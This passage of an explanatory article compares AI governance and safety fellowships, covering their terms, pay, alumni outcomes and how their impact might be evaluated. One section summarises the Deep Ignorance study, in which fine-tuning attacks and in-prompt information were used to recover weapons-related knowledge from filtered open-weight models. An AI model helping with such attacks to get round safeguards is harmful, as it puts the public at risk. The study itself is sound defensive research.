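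Students have more options. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub runs MARS, which matches students and early-career researchers with experienced mentors. Participants meet in person for a week and then continue remotely. The 2025 call covered technical and policy projects. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* is entirely remote and accepts people with a technical or policy background, from undergraduates to mid-career professionals. Students in London can also try Impact Research Groups, an eight-week team research programme with an AI governance stream.

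Part-time programmes are often easier to get into, though not always. SPAR accepted about 18% of applicants in autumn 2025, according to yeedrag, who got in. The Future Impact Group's part-time fellowship, which asked for five to ten hours a week in 2024, now reportedly accepts fewer than 2%.

### GovAI and LASR Labs

The fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is the most direct full-time alternative to ERA and Pivotal for governance research. Fellows on its Research Track choose their own topic and have a supervisor from GovAI's team or network. They spend the first two weeks exploring the field before settling on a proposal, then have ten weeks for the project, which is as long as ERA's entire fellowship. This suits newcomers who have relevant expertise but no research question yet.

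However, GovAI probably expects its applicants to have more qualifications or experience. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* lists no formal requirements, but GovAI expects most of its strongest candidates to have studied a relevant subject at postgraduate level, done research, or worked in policy or a related field. Applicants submit a written application, and some also take a 20-minute automated test of abstract reasoning. A paid work test follows, then an interview and reference checks. For applicants who reach the work test, the payment offsets some of the cost of time in Pivotal's model.

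LASR Labs is for people who want to do technical safety research. Participants spend a week studying possible projects, then work in teams of three or four to write and submit an academic paper. LASR Labs asks for machine learning experience and strong quantitative skills, so it isn't a route into governance for a lawyer or political scientist. An engineer who wants to work on auditing models might still find it useful, since past projects have included evaluations. Like ERA, it admits people before they know their project, which yeedrag thought seemed risky for anyone who already has a definite topic in mind.

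The table uses the organisers' terms for their latest or next cohorts, except that the hours for MARS are from 2025.

| Programme | Length | Time | Pay | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, governance course | 6 days or 6 weeks | About 40 hours in all | None; free to attend | Learning the field |
| AI Governance Taskforce | 12 weeks | 8 hours a week | None | Policy research by experienced professionals |
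| MARS | About 3 months | 8–15 or more hours a week | None | A first research project |
| SPAR | 3 months | 5–20 hours a week | None | A first research project |
| ERA | 10 weeks | Full time | £10,000 | An individual project |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks; at least 15 from January 2027 | Full time | £6,000–£8,000 in summer 2026 | A project with a chosen mentor |
| GovAI, both tracks | 12 weeks | Full time | £12,000 | Research, or applied work for an organisation |
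| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | Full time | £15,000 | A technical paper written by a team |

GovAI and ERA both pay £1,000 a week, and LASR pays about £1,150. GovAI lists no free accommodation. According to its FAQ, ERA provides none and set its stipend with housing costs in mind. ERA and GovAI sponsor visas, and LASR helps participants get one.

ERA, Pivotal and GovAI all start their winter programmes on 18 January 2027, so nobody can do two of them in the same season. Anyone applying to several also has to start early, because GovAI was due to invite candidates to its work test in August, before ERA had opened applications. GovAI's summer programme runs from 7 June to 27 August 2027, and applications close on 22 November 2026.

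### For people who want policy work and not research

Most of these programmes are built around research, so they are a poor test for somebody who would rather organise meetings with officials or run a campaign. GovAI's Applied Track is the clearest exception. Fellows work on projects proposed by GovAI or partners such as the UK AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists past projects, including managing policy engagement work, organising a series of events and designing training for policymakers. GovAI says operations and communications staff, programme managers and policy engagement professionals are among the people the field needs most.

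GovAI recommends the Research Track to people who want to do policy-focused research or explain research to policymakers, because its researchers do their own policy engagement. That track would therefore suit a former parliamentary aide who wants to brief ministers on her own analysis of AI regulation. If she would rather arrange the briefings and keep the project running, the Applied Track would suit her better. If she can't yet tell which she would prefer, BlueDot's six-week course would let her learn more about the field before she asks an employer for three months' leave.

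## What fellows have produced and where they have gone

Claire Dennis came to ERA in the summer of 2023, just after a master's degree in public affairs at Princeton. She had represented Princeton at the COP27 climate summit and been a policy fellow at the Responsible AI Institute. At ERA she studied what the United Nations could do to govern AI. She and Hausenloy published the resulting paper, *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023), in September, within weeks of the end of the fellowship. They wrote it for an advisory body on AI that the UN had recently announced, and it appeared as a working paper of the UN University's Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR), without peer review.

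The paper is about foundation models, which developers train on broad data so that one model can do many tasks. Hausenloy and Dennis list ten reasons why these models are hard to govern. For example, tests cannot prove that a model is safe, and once a developer releases a model, anybody can copy it across borders. Expertise and computing power are concentrated in a few companies, mostly American, so the UN is badly placed to inspect anything. They also think that copying an existing international institution would not work for AI. They conclude that the UN should build agreement on norms and give less powerful countries a say, which would give technical regulation time to develop.

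Most of their eight recommendations fit that modest role, such as helping states agree on how to assess risks and evaluate models. Two are more ambitious: the advisory body should submit companies' safety plans to international scrutiny and advocate halting dangerous research. Without inspectors, it would depend on the companies' goodwill to scrutinize their plans and could do little more than appeal for a halt.

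Claire Dennis describes the ERA fellowship as a turning point, according to ERA's *Alumni outcomes*. She later became a research scholar at GovAI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. UNU-CPR's *Claire Dennis* also lists jobs as a US diplomat and as a consultant in the UN Secretary-General's office. ERA writes that she led the "International Report on AI Safety" while at GovAI. That is doubtful, because Yoshua Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report and its 2025 edition doesn't list Dennis as an author. UNU-CPR more plausibly writes that she worked on building scientific consensus about AI risks.

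ERA gave Dennis time to write something on AI governance that she could show employers. But somebody with her degree and experience had other ways into the field, so it's impossible to tell from her career alone how much difference the fellowship made.

### A paper that ERA helped to spread

Kyle O'Brien was an engineer at Microsoft for five years and did AI research on nights and weekends. After losing his job in 2025, he turned to AI safety full time and joined ERA's technical safety stream that summer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which came out in August, tested a way to make open-weight models safer. Anyone can download and modify these models, so safeguards added at the end of training are easy to remove. The team tried to keep dangerous knowledge out from the start by filtering the training data.

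They used a language model to list key terms from about 24,000 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep documents that looked harmless. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, then attacked them with further training on the kind of text the filters had removed. The filtered models resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments), more than ten times as long as models with existing safeguards, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

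However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information that somebody put in the prompt. No defence the team tried withstood an attack that combined such prompts with further training. The models were small, and the tests used multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge. The paper is still relevant to governance because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and a regulator could ask for filtering beforehand.

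In an anonymous testimonial on ERA's site, the writer, presumably O'Brien, credits the fellowship with a "big counterfactual impact" on *Deep Ignorance* and how the team shared it. But the fellowship doesn't deserve credit for most of the research. According to ERA's list of that summer's fellows, O'Brien had already finished his contract with EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, where the team worked, and his project at ERA was on a different method. The idea came from Stella Biderman of EleutherAI.

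In the testimonial, the writer says only that their focus on getting the work in front of people at frontier companies came from advice from the research manager, speakers and other fellows. The paper's acknowledgements fit this account, as they include some financial support from ERA and thanks to five other fellows from the same cohort for helpful discussions. These sources don't show whether any company changed its practice as a result. In October, O'Brien (2025) announced that he would be a research manager for ERA's next winter fellowships, so he would be giving that kind of advice himself.

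In another anonymous testimonial for Pivotal Research, a 2024 fellow described working on a startup for "white box" model access, which lets outsiders examine a model's internals as well as its answers. Auditors would need such access to check some of what companies say about their models. The fellow was also about to start GovAI's winter fellowship, and thought that working at LISA had brought fellows to the attention of leading organisations.

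### Lists of alumni

ERA says it has supported more than 200 fellows through its programmes, and it names 27 alumni with their employers. Four are at GovAI, three at the UK AI Security Institute, two at RAND and two at the Institute for Law & AI. The rest are at 16 other organisations, including the Future of Life Institute, Apollo Research and Harvard.

The list is somewhat out of date. Dennis is still listed at GovAI, although her profile on the same page lists her at Microsoft. Edward Kembery is also listed at GovAI, but he was at the Safe AI Forum by November 2025, when Häberli and Räuker announced him as a Pivotal mentor. The mentors they announced also included Oscar Delaney, another of the 27 and a CERI fellow in 2022. According to CSER, Catherine Brewer studied state surveillance in the same CERI cohort. She now works at Coefficient Giving, the main funder of both fellowships.

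ERA chose these 27 people because they work on risks from frontier AI, and it describes them as only some of the alumni who do. Dividing 27 by 200 gives about 13%, but that is not the share of fellows who stay in the field, because any number of the other 170 or more could also be working in AI safety. To calculate that share, ERA would have to look up everyone in a cohort, including people who left the field or stopped answering emails.

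Pivotal had 129 alumni from seven cohorts by April 2026. That total must go back to the Swiss programme of 2021, so it includes people who never worked on AI. Häberli and colleagues name GovAI, the UK AI Security Institute, SaferAI, the AI Futures Project and Google DeepMind among the places where alumni have worked. Others have started doctorates at Oxford, Stanford, EPFL and Max Planck. "A handful" have founded organisations, including PRISM Evals, Catalyze Impact and Moirai, and Pivotal had earlier named KIRA too. These are also selected examples, with no count of how many alumni worked at each employer.

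### Ratings and extensions

Pivotal publishes average satisfaction figures, including a net promoter score. Respondents rate how likely they are to recommend the programme from 0 to 10, and the score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or lower. Pivotal reported 88 for its 2024 cohort and 64 in April 2026. MATS, the larger research programme, reported 74 for its winter 2023–24 cohort.

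The drop in net promoter score from 88 to 64 probably looks worse than it is. The average answer to the same question fell only from 9.33 to 9.1, and in a group of 15, one person answering 8 instead of 9 lowers the score by nearly seven points. A score of 88 is not possible with 15 answers (the nearest are 87 and 93), so at least one fellow probably did not respond in 2024. It is also unclear whether the later score covers one cohort or several. Häberli and colleagues take the ratings "seriously but not too seriously", because programmes could easily game them and satisfaction is not the same as research impact.

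The share of fellows who get an extension is unclear, though it might be a better sign of success, since somebody has to judge the research worth more money. In November 2025, Häberli and Räuker wrote that 70% of recent fellows were doing funded extensions. Harvard FAS Career Services, advertising the same round, wrote that 70% of fellows *who applied* for an extension got one. The two statements agree only if every fellow applied. If 15 out of 20 fellows had applied, for example, a 70% success rate would mean only about half the cohort continued.

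The second version is probably right. By April 2026, Häberli and colleagues had reported an acceptance rate of about 90% for the latest cohort. Ogar (2026), in a notice for the same fellowship, gives a rate of 70–90% over recent cohorts. It is still unclear how many fellows apply.

### Clay's 647 alumni

The best attempt by someone outside the programmes to track fellows is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which he began as a participant in Impact Research Groups. Clay went through the profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job, and counted how many people did another fellowship before or after.

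| Fellowship | People in dataset | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| Talos (policy) | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
| Apart (technical research) | 52 | 6 (11.5%) | 9 (17.3%) |
| PIBBSS (for experienced researchers) | 31 | 5 (16.1%) | 3 (9.7%) |
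| Tarbell (journalism) | 21 | 1 (4.8%) | 0 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 0 |
| **All nine** | **647** | **80 (12.4%)** | **72 (11.1%)** |

The rows add up to 665, probably because some people appear under more than one fellowship.

Clay suggests that ERA may be a "feeder" for other fellowships, since twice as many of its alumni did one afterwards as before. He found this surprising, given how competitive ERA is. But the numbers are too small to tell ERA apart from Pivotal. If we treat the alumni as a random sample, the 95% intervals are roughly 12–29% for ERA and 6–23% for Pivotal. ERA seems to be above the overall average, but MATS makes up a third of the dataset and pulls that average down. Without MATS, the average is about 13%, and Talos and Apart are close to ERA.

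Pivotal's figure may also be low because many of its fellows had hardly had time to start another programme. The dataset includes people who were still doing their fellowship, and Pivotal's intake more than doubled between 2024 and 2025.

The links between particular fellowships are more useful to somebody interested in governance. Clay counted moves in both directions and found 13 between ERA and GovAI and four between Pivotal and GovAI. No two programmes had more than 13. Only eight people in the dataset had done any fellowship before ERA, so at least five of the 13 went from ERA to GovAI, but the other eight could have gone either way. Oskar Galeev, for instance, was a winter fellow at GovAI before he joined ERA in 2025, while Patrick Fitz and Brandon Sayler, from the same ERA cohort, went from ERA to GovAI. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) lists them among 36 fellows,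 along with Hanna Pálya, who had been a CERI fellow in 2022.

ERA may help people get into GovAI, or the two may favor the same kinds of applicants. Doing a second fellowship is also not clearly a good outcome. Clay thought it inefficient that more than 10% of alumni did another one. A reader replied that a fellowship provides both mentoring and money for a career change, and that some people need six months of this instead of three. Others may do a second fellowship because they couldn't find a job.

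Clay could only count people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. His 84 ERA alumni are about two fifths of the 200 that ERA now reports, and his 67 Pivotal alumni are about half of its 129, although both totals are probably more recent than his data. Somebody who left for a bank has less reason to list an AI safety fellowship than somebody who went on to GovAI. Clay also notes that people are less likely to list junior programmes, so more fellows may have done another programme before ERA or Pivotal than the table suggests.

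This matters most for Clay's best-known figure, that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety. Suppose the dataset covers half of all alumni. The true share would be 40% if nobody in the missing half stayed in the field, and 65% if half of them did. Clay also used AI tools to extract the data quickly and had no formal definition of working in AI safety. When a surprised reader asked, he said he had been "eyeballing it a bit". He presents the 80% as a rough indication, and it is probably too high.

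### Would they have got there anyway?

Even a perfect count of careers would not measure the fellowship's counterfactual effect, the difference between what fellows did and what they would have done without it. Testimonials at least address this. One ERA fellow from 2023 thinks it "highly likely" that they would not have their current job without the fellowship, and credits the people they met. Fellows probably know who introduced them to an employer, which no dataset records, but they can't know whom they would have met that summer if ERA had turned them down. ERA also chose which 12 testimonials to publish.

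In 2023 ERA wrote that it was evaluating its impact in-house and might publish the evaluation. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) later audited 17 programmes, including ERA but not Pivotal. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of them. None of the 17 had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

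She proposes to compare people just above and just below the cutoff for admission. Programmes with hundreds of applicants per cohort cannot rank them precisely, so the two groups should be about equally promising. If far more of the admitted group work in AI safety 18 months later, the fellowship probably made the difference. The comparison would take little work because the programmes already have the scores and much of the career information is public, although they would need consent or another legal basis for using the data.

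The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* used data on more than 2,000 applicants to four American public service fellowships and compared fellows with finalists who didn't take part. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to have a government job. The gap then shrank but lasted until at least eight years after the fellowship began. There is little reason to expect the same effect from ERA and Pivotal, since the American programmes exist to bring people into government jobs.

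Small cohorts are the main obstacle. To detect a rise from 40% to 70% reliably, a study would need about 40 people in each group, which is more than a whole ERA cohort. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70% would take about 90 in each group. If the study counts only fellows near the cutoff, even several cohorts may not be enough, which is why Thomas-Walters would prefer to pool programmes. At Pivotal, each mentor has their own applicants, so there may be no single cutoff. Some of the people ERA narrowly rejects will do another fellowship instead, so the study would partly measure how much better ERA is than Pivotal or GovAI. That comparison would interest an applicant with several offers, but it would understate the benefit of ERA over no fellowship.

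Several readers objected that the design measures the wrong people, because a programme's impact may come mostly from its best two or three fellows, who are far above the cutoff. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That seems right for getting a job, but less so for starting an organisation or meeting a collaborator.

She also points out that comparing applicants cannot show how much the field gains when a former fellow gets a job. Like a place on a fellowship, that job would usually have gone to somebody else, so the field gains only the difference between the two people. Measuring that difference would require asking employers whom they would have hired instead, and Thomas-Walters found no programme that had published anything on this. Ryan Kidd of MATS said that Coefficient Giving had investigated his programme's impact in detail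 but had not published the results, and he expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees. Those may include ERA and Pivotal.
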